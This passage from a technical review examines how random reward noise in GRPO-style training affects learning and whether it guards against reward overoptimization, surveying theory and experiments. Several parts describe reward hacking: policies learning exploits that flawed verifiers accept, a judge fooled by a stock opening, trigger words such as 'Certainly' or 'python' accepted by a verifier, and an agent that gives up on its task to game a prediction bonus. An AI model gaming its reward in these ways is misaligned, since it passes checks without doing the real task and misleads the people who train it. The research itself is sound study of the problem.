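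Suppose half the responses to a prompt are correct and the trainer subtracts the mean reward of 0.5. The centred reward is either $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, so its square is always 0.25. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 doubles the average square to 0.5, so the trainer needs about twice as many responses for an equally reliable update. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 raises the average square by less than 0.4 per cent.

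Recurring scoring errors stay in the average gradient, so the noise can only delay the policy in learning from them. In the earlier example, with noise of 0.5 on every score, the exploit refinement worth 0.02 points takes about 1,250 pairs of responses to stand out from the noise, whereas the one-point improvement takes a single pair. The delay depends only on the size of the difference, so the noise delays small genuine improvements just as much as small exploits, and it barely delays large exploits.

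### Randomly flipped marks

Now let a verifier pass an incorrect response with probability $a$ and fail a correct one with probability $b$. Correct responses earn $1-b$ on average and incorrect ones earn $a$. The gap between them, which is 1 for a perfect verifier, shrinks to

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. Flipping each mark with 20 per cent probability gives $J = 0.6$, and raising the probability to 50 per cent gives $J = 0$.

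Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to GRPO in a simplified model. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt incorrectly, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the noisy marks. With just one correct and one incorrect way to answer, $p$ changes over training as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

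Everything on the right except $J$ is positive whenever the policy gives both correct and incorrect answers, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. If $J$ is positive, incorrect answers die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts without a pull either way. If it is negative, incorrect answers take over. Rad and colleagues call the positive case "rate, not fate" because noise slows training but does not change where it ends.

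They estimate that $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps. The slowdown varies during training because noise also changes $\sigma(p)$. With 20 per cent of rewards flipped, their equation gives 60 per cent of the noise-free speed when half the answers are correct, and 41 per cent when 90 per cent of them are. Late in training, the error falls as $1/t^2$ if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only as $1/t$ if it sometimes does.

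They tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, using about 10,000 Python problems, groups of eight and no KL penalty. They flipped unit-test results at fixed rates and trained for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model scored about 12.8 per cent on held-out problems.

| False positives | False negatives | $J$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
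| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at $J = 0$ is clear. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up, so the "fate" half of the claim rests on the theory.

Of the two runs at $J = 0.3$, the one with false negatives did better. Rad and colleagues take this as support for their late-training rates, but those rates predict the opposite order. A policy that solves one problem in seven is far from late training, and at that stage the full equation does favor the false-negative run. Few responses pass, so $\sigma(p)$ is small and each pass earns a large advantage.

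The size of this effect depends on the group size. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that, for a binary reward in a group of $G$ responses, the expected update is exactly the gradient of the pass rate times a factor between $2(G-1)/G$ and $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 1.75 and 2.65 for groups of eight. The proof also holds for noisy rewards, where the gradient of the pass rate is $J$ times the gradient of accuracy. Normalization can therefore change the $J$ scaling by a factor of at most about 1.5 for groups of eight. The formula predicts that, of the two runs at $J = 0.3$, the one with false negatives initially learns about 25 per cent faster.

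A positive $J$ also offers limited protection, because it depends on an average over incorrect responses. Suppose a verifier passes 90 per cent of correct answers, 10 per cent of ordinary wrong ones and every instance of some exploit, which makes up 1 per cent of the wrong answers. Then $J$ is about 0.79, but the exploit receives an average reward of 1 and a correct answer only 0.9, so training favors the exploit. Once the exploit accounts for more than 89 per cent of the wrong answers, $J$ is negative. The theory of Rad and colleagues allows the error rates to change during training, but their experiments kept them fixed.

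### The same optimum as a heavier KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the policy in Rad and colleagues' model settles at a single mixture of correct and incorrect answers instead of converging to all of one kind. The share of incorrect answers is lower than in the reference model if $J$ is positive, the same if $J$ is zero, and higher if $J$ is negative.

Without normalization, the effect of flips on this balance is easy to derive. The expected noisy reward is $a + J\,\mathbb{E}[r]$, so with a KL weight of $B$ training maximizes

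$$a + J\,\mathbb{E}[r] - B\,D_{\mathrm{KL}} = a + J\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{B}{J}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)$$

Adding a constant to an objective or multiplying it by a positive number does not change which policy maximizes it. The best policy under noisy rewards is therefore the best policy under clean rewards with a KL weight of $B/J$, where $B$ is the original KL weight and $J$ is the factor by which the noise scales the expected reward. If the noise flips 20 per cent of rewards, $J$ is 0.6, so a KL weight of 0.05 acts like 0.083.

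If the verifier always accepts a certain exploit and the trainer flips 20 per cent of the verifier's marks, correct answers and exploits both average 0.8, and rejected answers average 0.2. Their lead over rejected answers shrinks from 1 to 0.6. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy has the same ratio of exploits to correct answers as the reference model, with or without the noise. Rad and colleagues predict that, without a KL penalty, whichever accepted approach is most common at the start will crowd out the others. An exploit that starts out more common than any single correct approach would therefore crowd out the correct ones at any positive $J$.

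Flips do help when an exploit scores higher than an honest answer. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the exploit scores 0.2 higher, and the trainer replaces $r$ with $1-r$ one time in five. At a KL weight of 0.05, the optimal policy without noise multiplies the odds of the exploit against the honest answer by $e^{4}$, about 55. With noise, the factor is $e^{2.4}$, about 11. But raising the KL weight to 0.083 has the same effect without making the updates noisier. A heavier KL penalty did not raise the peak true reward in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so noise that works this way should not raise it either.

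El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove a similar result with normalization. They track the probability $c$ of a correct answer, starting from the reference model's $c_{\mathrm{ref}}$, when each round of training fully optimizes its objective:

$$c_{\mathrm{new}} = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-c_{\mathrm{ref}}}{c_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\exp\!\Big(-\dfrac{J}{B\,\tilde\sigma(c)}\Big)}$$

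Here $\tilde\sigma(c)$ is the standard deviation of the noisy marks. Noise lowers the accuracy at which this process settles. For example, with $c_{\mathrm{ref}} = 0.2$ and $B = 1$, accuracy settles at about 68 per cent with clean marks and 45 per cent with 20 per cent of marks flipped. Clean marks with $B = 1/0.6$ also lead to about 45 per cent. With a KL penalty, then, noise affects the final accuracy, whereas without one it affects only the rate at which accuracy changes.

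They also tested a correction that subtracts $a$ from every mark and divides by $J$. GRPO's normalization would cancel this correction, so they mainly used a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean already removes $a$, so the correction only makes the reward $1/J$ times larger relative to the KL penalty. With 20 per cent false positives and 30 per cent false negatives, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on grade-school maths problems from 65.9 to 70.6 per cent, compared with 74.3 per cent with clean marks.

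This recovery would be expected if noise acts like a heavier KL penalty, although larger update steps could also contribute. On Llama-3.2-1B, the correction raised accuracy from 53.0 to 68.5 per cent. The KL argument does not explain why this is higher than the 65.7 per cent reached with clean rewards.

### What group normalization does to small noise

If eight responses to one prompt are all correct and all score 1, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the scores differ only by their noise, and GRPO divides those differences by their own standard deviation. The resulting advantages are of ordinary size, typically around 1, and would be the same if the noise were a tenth as large. Each response is equally likely to draw favorable noise, so its expected advantage is still zero, but any single update pushes the policy in a random direction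 as strongly as real reward differences would.

If four of the eight responses are correct, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the same noise is only 6 per cent of that. The noise therefore has little effect on prompts from which the policy can still learn, but it dominates the update on prompts where all responses are correct or all are wrong. As the policy improves and more prompts fall into the second group, a growing share of its updates is pure noise.

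This happens in ReDit, which typically uses noise of about 0.029 and adds it before normalization. Wei and colleagues' variance formula assumes no normalization, so it greatly understates the noise in unanimous groups. They argue that the nonzero gradients from these groups encourage exploration, and they report faster training than with plain GRPO. But these gradients contain no information about which response is better, whatever the cause of the speedup.

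With graded rewards, normalization can amplify real differences in the same way. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommender systems, points out that a response that scores higher than seven equal ones gets the same advantage as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones, however small its lead. A refinement to an exploit that raises the reward by 0.02 can therefore get an advantage of 2.65.

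In this case, noise can suppress a small exploit much more than a large genuine gain. Adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to rewards with standard deviation $s$ makes the divisor roughly $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, which keeps it from becoming tiny. Noise of 0.5 would cut the expected advantage of the 0.02-point refinement from 2.65 to about 0.04. In a group with four correct and four incorrect answers, the expected advantages would fall only from 1 to about 0.7.

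A trainer can get the same protection without randomness by not dividing by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses when a reward model supplied the scores, but made little difference on maths problems that could be marked exactly. Like noise, this change reduces the weight of small real improvements.

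*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage the amplification can do. Wang trained Qwen3-4B on simulated household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and a small bonus for correctly predicting the agent's next observation. When every attempt at a task failed, the remaining differences in reward came mostly from the bonus, and normalization amplified them. The agent learned to stay in predictable situations. Its predictions became perfect, but its success rate fell to 1 per cent, compared with 49.5 per cent without the bonus. Shrinking the bonus tenfold changed neither the size of the advantages nor the outcome, but removing the division by the standard deviation raised the success rate to 51.6 per cent.

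Wang also replaced the bonus with random noise of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. Success dropped to 23.4 per cent, but the policy did not collapse. These results come mostly from single runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but amplified noise alone appears to have eliminated about half the agent's successes, while an equally large signal that the agent could exploit eliminated nearly all of them.

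### Flipping a whole group at once

The trainer can also flip all the marks in a group together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, analyse a scheme that leaves a group alone with probability $1-p$ and otherwise replaces every reward $r_i$ in it with $1-r_i$. (Here $p$ is the flip probability.) A flip reverses each reward's distance from the mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so it turns every advantage $A_i$ into $-A_i$. The expected advantage is

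$$(1-p)A_i + p(-A_i) = (1-2p)A_i$$

This is exact even with normalization, and $1-2p$ is $J$ for symmetric flips. Unanimous groups stay unanimous when the whole group is flipped, so they add no noise. Flipping each response separately gives the same expected rewards, but it scrambles the ranking within the group and can make a unanimous group look mixed. In a coding experiment, Plesner and colleagues measured little loss from whole-group flips at rates up to 20 per cent.

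For each group, their scheme with unequal error rates independently decides whether to mark all incorrect responses as correct, with false-positive probability $a$, and whether to mark all correct responses as incorrect, with false-negative probability $b$. If both happen, the group's advantages reverse. If only one happens, every response gets the same mark and the advantages vanish. The expected advantage is $(1-a-b)A_i$, again $J$ times the clean value. Swapping $a$ and $b$ changes nothing, so this scheme cannot show whether false positives do more harm than false negatives.

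The identity applies to advantages, but clipping prevents it from carrying over directly to policy updates. GRPO usually takes several gradient steps on one batch of responses. At each step, it computes the ratio $\rho$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy generated the batch. Once a change has taken $\rho$ past a set limit, clipping removes the incentive to push it further. Plesner and colleagues set the limits at 0.80 and 1.28.

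Suppose a token has reached $\rho = 1.4$ and its advantage is $+1$. The token is past the upper clipping limit, so its gradient is zero. If a flip changes the advantage to $-1$, clipping does not apply, because lowering the token's probability would move $\rho$ back towards the limits. The gradient with respect to $\rho$ is then $-1$. With 20 per cent flips, the average gradient is $-0.2$, whereas scaling the clean gradient by 0.6 would leave it at zero. Flips therefore pull tokens outside the limits back towards the policy that generated the batch.

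On the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1 and the scaling is exact. But the optimizer, Adam, adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the gradient by 0.6 does not necessarily shrink the step by the same factor. The experiments also kept an unflipped penalty of 0.25 for answers without a code block, so the policy could learn something about format even when half the groups were flipped.

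### Could the extra noise favor flat solutions?

Damian and colleagues proved that fresh label noise in supervised learning can steer a network towards flat solutions. Reward noise might do the same for a policy, but apparently no one has proved it. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) describes the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to favour some solutions over others, as "far less understood" in reinforcement learning. The paper's theorem links how well a controller handles new starting states to exploration during training, not to reward noise.

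Reward noise enters the update as $\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, so it is strongest where the policy's probabilities are most sensitive to its parameters. Label noise likewise enters through the gradient of the network's output. But the drift towards flatness also requires stronger noise in directions where the loss curves more sharply, as *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (2022) explains. The curvature of the expected reward depends on which responses score well, so there is no general reason for it to match the sensitivity of the probabilities.

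Label noise does not always lead to flat solutions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a model in which noise of equal strength across the outputs leads to the flattest solution, but unequal noise leads to sharper ones.

A simple model suggests that reward noise can also leave a policy with less varied answers. Suppose the policy chooses among a few fixed answers and has one adjustable score per answer, which a softmax turns into probabilities $\pi_i$. The squared gradient length in the variance formula then averages $1-\sum_i \pi_i^2$. This is 0.5 for two equally likely answers and about 0.02 for a 99-to-1 split. Noise therefore changes the policy least when it nearly always gives the same answer, so a policy driven only by noise will tend to stay near that state. The answer it repeats could as easily be an exploit as a correct one.

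Plesner and colleagues ran a small test of noisy rewards on the Ackley function, a two-dimensional surface with many local optima, but did not measure flatness in their language models. In the Ackley test, some searches with noisy rewards left their starting basin and moved towards the global optimum, while searches without noise stayed near where they began. Noise can therefore help a search escape a local optimum, but the test had a single objective with no separate true reward, so it could not measure overoptimization.

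## What have experiments with random reward noise found?

In most experiments, a moderate amount of random reward noise lowers a policy's accuracy only slightly, and in one series a very small amount speeds up training. None of the experiments shows that such noise keeps a policy from exploiting a flawed reward, mainly because researchers have usually added it to a verifier that was already accurate. The harm ranges from almost nothing to a complete collapse of training, depending on the model, the training setup and whether the noise affects single responses or whole groups.

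### Small noise on exact marks

Wei and colleagues developed ReDit, which adds small random numbers to a verifier's scores, for cases where those scores take only a few values. When scores are only 0 or 1, the responses in many groups all get the same score, so those groups give no gradient. They also saw sudden spikes in the size of the gradient with these scores. They added fresh noise to every score, either uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 or Gaussian with the same standard deviation, about 0.029.

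Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with a sibling that reads images for the geometry problems. They trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, MATH of competition problems and Geometry3K of geometry problems with diagrams. Accuracy on the test problems, in per cent, was:

| | GSM8K | MATH | Geometry3K |
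|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.91 | 39 | 40.43 |
| GRPO | 89.07 | 48.01 | 43.10 |
| GRPO with Gaussian noise | 90.76 | 52.55 | 44.67 |
| GRPO with uniform noise | 90.46 | 51.96 | 44.36 |

The noisy runs took about 1,000 steps to pass the level plain GRPO reached in 9,000. Noise also added 1.6 to 1.8 points on GSM8K under three other training algorithms, and it helped four models from the Llama and Mistral families. But a fifth of the usual noise improved little on plain GRPO, and ten times the usual amount could worsen performance.

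The reason ReDit works is less clear. GRPO amplifies tiny noise in unanimous groups because it divides by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, one of the other algorithms, skips that division, so the noise stays tiny. Its accuracy still rose with ReDit, from 86.1 to 87.7 per cent, so amplification cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the smaller gains could be chance, since GSM8K has 1,319 test problems and each score has a sampling error of roughly 0.8 points, before counting differences between training runs. The 4.5-point gain on MATH is too large to be explained by the choice of test problems.

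Wei and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. An existing theorem sets a minimum time that a policy needs to improve, and this minimum falls as the variance of the reward rises. They argue that noise raises the variance and so lowers the minimum. But lowering the minimum does not itself make training faster. The variance in the theorem also measures how far the reward separates different responses, and noise that is unrelated to the responses does not separate them.

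In the ReDit experiment most relevant to overoptimization, Wei and colleagues replaced the verifier's marks with continuous scores between 0 and 1 from a reward model trained on human preferences, then applied the same kind of noise. The noise made no discernible difference to training speed or final performance. They conclude that ReDit helps only with sparse, discrete rewards. This fits their proposed mechanism, because continuous scores rarely tie, so almost every group already has a gradient.

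We would also expect a learned reward model to have exploitable errors. If small random noise protected a policy from them, final performance should have improved here, but it did not. I would not treat this as strong evidence against noise, though. Wei and colleagues did not set out to measure overoptimization, so it is unclear whether the policy trained without noise had begun to exploit the reward model. Noise of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 is also too small to hide all but very slight differences in score.

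### Flipped marks

Plesner and colleagues tested much larger disturbances. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and rewarded a response by the share of tests it passed. Their main experiment reversed the test results of whole groups at random, with a fresh draw each time. With 48 prompts in a batch, a rate of 10 per cent reverses about five groups per batch. They measured progress on 90 other problems, always with correct test results, and averaged two late checkpoints:

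| Groups flipped | Runs | Tests passed | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 89.0% | |
| 10% | 6 | 88.4% | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 88.4% | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 87.0% | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 80.6% | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

With up to 20 per cent noise, the average loss is below one point, but the intervals include losses of three points or more. The intervals cover only differences between training runs. There are 90 problems, so each one counts for 1.1 points, and a different set could give somewhat different results.

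Flips did more harm when they hit responses separately than when they hit a whole group at once. At a rate of 10 per cent, reversing every test result for randomly chosen responses lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from about 90 to 86.4 per cent, and reversing individual test results lowered it to 85.4 per cent. GLM4 9B, a model from another developer, lost 3 to 4 points. When a faulty test gave the wrong result for every response in a group, the loss was only about one point. These comparisons use one or two noisy runs per setting, but both models show the same pattern. The algebra also predicts this pattern, because separate flips scramble the ranking of responses within a group.

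Noise did even less damage in a smaller test on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen3 8B scored 54.0 per cent before training and 60.0 per cent after training without noise. It scored 60.4 per cent when 5 per cent of groups were flipped and 60.3 per cent when 30 per cent were. Each figure comes from a single run on 198 questions.

Maths experiments with one model gave a similar result. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40 per cent of the rewards while training Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy still rose from about 5 to 72 per cent, compared with 75 per cent with clean rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) add that these flips applied to whole questions and that the model learned nothing when 50 per cent of rewards were flipped.

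Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed in the same study when only 30 per cent of rewards were flipped. At that level $J$ is 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse. In the Python experiments, the model did almost as well with group flips of 20 per cent as with clean training, with best scores of 64.3 and 65.8 per cent respectively. Those experiments used a lower flip rate, a different task and a different algorithm, so it is hard to tell what caused the collapse.

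El Mansouri and colleagues found some of the largest losses. They chose at random, separately for each response, whether to flip its mark, and trained with groups of five responses, a small KL penalty and no clipping. Across five models and 16 settings, the flips lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points. The largest loss was for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, which fell from 65.7 to 35.0 per cent when the verifier passed 40 per cent of wrong answers and failed 50 per cent of correct ones. These are single runs, and some differences are clearly due to chance. For example, Llama-3.2-3B scored higher on MATH with heavy noise (52.6 per cent) than with light noise (51.0 per cent).

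Reward noise may reduce accuracy on other tasks as well as the training task. Gupta and Joshi report a result by Cai and colleagues in which noisy maths rewards reduced Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9 per cent. Some of the noise in that study depended on the format of the response, so random flips may not have caused the whole drop. But most of the other experiments tested only the skill they trained, so they would not have detected a similar drop.

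### Did noise ever beat a clean reward?

If noise works as a regularizer, as it can in supervised learning, some noisy runs should end up better than clean ones. An earlier version of the paper by Plesner and colleagues suggested that a little noise keeps the model from overfitting its training problems, because Qwen3 8B ended training at 88.0 per cent with 10 per cent of groups flipped and at 86.4 per cent without noise.

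That clean figure came from only two runs. With four clean runs and six noisy ones, the averages are 88.4 and 88.3 per cent, so the advantage has disappeared. GLM4 9B still scores 1.1 points higher with noise, but with three runs on each side, that gap is only about 1.6 standard errors. The current version of the paper describes a regularizing benefit as untested.

Two other results from these experiments hint at a benefit without establishing one. The share of problems that Qwen3 8B solved at least once in 16 tries peaked at 93.3 per cent with 20 per cent flips and at 89.4 per cent without. The gap is three or four problems, and it comes from two runs per setting, each taken at its best checkpoint. Late in training, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 65.8 to 50.5 per cent with clean rewards and from 65.1 to 54.2 per cent with 10 per cent flips. The noise may have reduced the decline, but there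 was only one noisy run, and its score still fell by 10.9 points, compared with 15.3 for clean rewards.

The corrected runs by El Mansouri and colleagues offer a better test than they may seem to. Their correction makes the average mark equal to the true one, so what remains is an accurate reward plus random noise with mean zero. For a correct response, the variance of that noise is

$$\frac{b(1-b)}{J^2}$$

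where $b$ is the false-negative rate, and the formula for incorrect responses uses the false-positive rate instead. With 10 per cent false positives and 20 per cent false negatives, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57 on correct responses and 0.43 on incorrect ones, which is 15 to 20 times the usual amount in ReDit.

The corrected run beat the clean one in 4 of the 16 settings. Three of these wins were for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, where the corrected runs scored 70.6, 71.0 and 68.5 per cent and the clean run scored 65.7 per cent. The fourth was for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, with 53.0 against 52.8 per cent. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as a regularizer. But the three larger wins all use the same clean run for comparison, so one unlucky run could explain all of them. In the other 12 settings, the corrected run scored lower than the clean one, even though its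 reward was exactly right on average. Qwen3-4B on MATH scored 7 points lower under light noise and 21 lower under heavy noise.

### Wrong answers in the key

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) finds noise much more harmful. Zhu and Kang found correct answers mixed into training data that earlier work had presented as 100 per cent wrong. After they rechecked the data, a model trained on truly incorrect answers did 8 to 10 per cent worse on maths benchmarks than one trained on clean data. Algorithms expected to cope better with noise did about as well as basic GRPO. On a task that turns questions into database queries, real mistakes by human annotators lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 per cent.

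Unlike random flips, the errors in this study are systematic, because a wrong entry in an answer key is wrong every time the question comes up. Gupta and Joshi explain that Zhu and Kang built their wrong labels from the model's own wrong answers. The policy could therefore already produce the responses that the faulty key rewarded, and training could reinforce them. A recheck showed that 16.4 per cent of the supposedly wrong labels were correct, because the original key was incomplete or the comparison with it had failed.

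The result therefore does not contradict the experiments with flips. In supervised learning, too, a network can fit wrong labels if they stay the same, while labels that change at random average out. Anyone adding noise on purpose would draw new noise each time and avoid this particular harm.

It is still surprising that a model trained only on wrong answers loses so little. Training can apparently bring out much of what maths benchmarks measure, even without accurate marking.

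### Rewards unrelated to the answer

The extreme case of reward noise is a reward that has nothing to do with the response. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's family of specialized maths models, on random and even incorrect rewards. Accuracy still improved substantially, according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested three such rewards. The first gives each response a 1 or a 0 at random, with equal probability. The second rewards wrong answers and penalizes correct ones, and the third rewards a wrong answer that the model gives most often.

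A coin-toss reward has $J = 0$, so it should make the policy drift without improving. One explanation for the gains is memorization. If a model saw the benchmark problems during earlier training, almost any further training on maths might bring back the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results of this kind to such contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* searched for the layers that switch the network into recalling answers. For those tests, though, it counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model could also start getting a question right for other reasons, so this definition partly assumes that the gains come from memorization.

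Another explanation involves clipping, for which standard GRPO usually sets the limits at a 20 per cent change in a token's probability in either direction. Under a coin-toss reward, clipping on average pulls a token's probability back whenever it has moved outside those limits.

A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20 per cent, because that would take it above 1, so clipping only ever pulls it back up after a fall. A token with a probability of 0.01 can leave the clipping limits in either direction, and clipping undoes its rises as well as its falls. Over many updates, this difference can favor whatever the policy already does most often, which raises accuracy if that tends to be right.

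*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) supports a version of this account. It finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy (how widely it spreads its probabilities) and make little use of information in the reward. Its training data do not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, so leaked training problems are a less likely explanation for its results. It also warns that a low-entropy policy can settle on a poor solution, so it does not recommend entropy as a substitute for a real reward signal.

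The two explanations are compatible, because training that reinforces a model's habits may also make it recall memorized answers more reliably. An experiment by Lv and colleagues fits both. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to", whether or not its answers were correct. Its accuracy peaked at over 70 per cent, close to the result with accurate rewards. The training seems mostly to have strengthened a way of working that the model already had.

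This weakens the evidence that Qwen models tolerate noisy maths rewards, since reaching 72 per cent with 40 per cent of the marks flipped is less impressive if a model can reach 70 per cent without anyone checking its answers. The marks still had some effect, because the same model learned nothing when half of them were flipped. Plesner and colleagues left maths out of their experiments because earlier Qwen models had behaved oddly, and Wei and colleagues tested ReDit on other model families for the same reason.

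### Why the results differ

If $J$ alone determined the outcome, experiments with similar values should show similar losses. At $J$ of 0.2 to 0.3 they do not:

| Experiment | Model | What each flip affects | $J$ | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Whole group | 0.2 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Whole group | 0.2 | 89.0% | 80.6% |
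| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Test results | 0.3 | 20.8% | 16.0% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | One response | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | One response | 0.3 | 74.3% | 62.2% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | One response | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% |

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the apparent conflicts between studies, such as whether an imperfect verifier is good enough or noisy data is destructive, arise because the studies tested different kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger tend to gradually reduce accuracy. In one study they cite, correcting a rule-based verifier's wrongful rejections raised accuracy from 51.8 to 54.5 per cent. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger can stall or ruin training, sometimes even when they are rare at first.

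All the errors in the table are random, so the differences between its results must have another cause. They depend partly on whether the flips preserve the ranking within a group and on how long training lasts. If noise only slows learning, a run with a fixed number of steps ends before the policy has caught up, and the slowdown looks like a permanent loss. With a KL penalty, part of the loss is permanent because noise worsens the best policy that training can reach. El Mansouri and colleagues used both a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes over the data.

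They also trained without clipping, which may have made their losses larger. In a short 50-step test with Llama-3.2-1B, normal clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, while very tight clipping lowered it. They did not run the same test with clean rewards, where clipping might have helped just as much. In that case, the lack of clipping would not explain the harm from noise.

The choice of model is the least understood factor. In the same setup and on the same MATH problems, heavy noise barely reduced Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy but cut Qwen3-4B's by more than half. Neither size nor a general weakness of the Llama family explains this difference, even though Llama-3.1-8B collapsed elsewhere. The survey documents such differences but offers no theory that predicts them, so a developer who wanted to add noise would have to test it on the specific model.

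### Tolerance and protection

A policy tolerates noise if it does nearly as well with noise as without it. To show that noise protects a policy from overoptimization, an experiment would need to train on a reward with an exploitable error, both with and without added noise, and measure the true reward separately. The true reward would have to peak higher or fall later in the noisy runs.

The flip experiments meet only part of this description. Lv, Plesner, El Mansouri, Rad and their colleagues all trained on deliberately flipped marks and measured accuracy with correct ones, so in a narrow sense they tracked true reward while adding noise. But the flips were the only error they studied. The clean reward was already the true one, so the best possible result was to match the clean run. ReDit has the same limitation in its main experiments, where Wei and colleagues describe the rule-based reward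 as "perfect". They also added noise to a fallible reward in a test with a reward model, but they reported speed and performance, not how far the score diverged from true quality.

Other experiments had an exploitable reward and a separate measure of success but added no noise. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score of Qwen3 8B peaked at 70.4 per cent early in training and then fell to 65.2 per cent, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 87.1 per cent and barely declined. Each judge was used in only one run, and the judges scored training problems while the true scores came from validation problems. Still, the run with the smaller judge looks like overoptimization, and it ended more than 20 points below the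 runs in which 30 per cent of groups were flipped at random.

Gupta and Joshi list similar cases. In one, the reward from a fine-tuned judge diverged from the true reward after about 450 steps. In another, a policy learned to fool a judge with a stock opening, and 94 per cent of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Repeating runs like these with random noise added to the judge's scores would directly test whether the noise protects against overoptimization, and would not take many more resources than the original experiments. None of the studies discussed here did this.

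Wang's experiment with household tasks comes somewhat closer, but it replaced the exploitable bonus with random noise instead of adding noise to it, so it cannot show whether noise would have weakened the exploit. The survey also describes work by Egashira and colleagues that randomized the exploit's reward, where the policy did not learn an exploit that worked only half the time.

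## Does an exploit that pays only sometimes still get learned?

A policy can fail to learn an exploit that is rewarded only sometimes if the exploit starts out rare and honest solutions soon earn more reward. In the most direct test, a policy collapsed when the verifier always accepted one exploit but learned almost normally when the verifier accepted it half the time. That test randomized only the exploit's reward, which a designer can't do directly without knowing the exploit. Rotating verifiers, occasional trusted checks and imperfect hack detectors can approximate the effect, but each has shown clear weaknesses in experiments.

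### Planted triggers in an arithmetic task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so they could add errors to the verifier and still measure true accuracy at every step. They trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, sampling four responses per problem and using each problem only once. Both models began at about 20 per cent accuracy and reached about 90 per cent with a correct verifier.

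On 500 new problems, the trained models scored as follows, in per cent:

| Verifier error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
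| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

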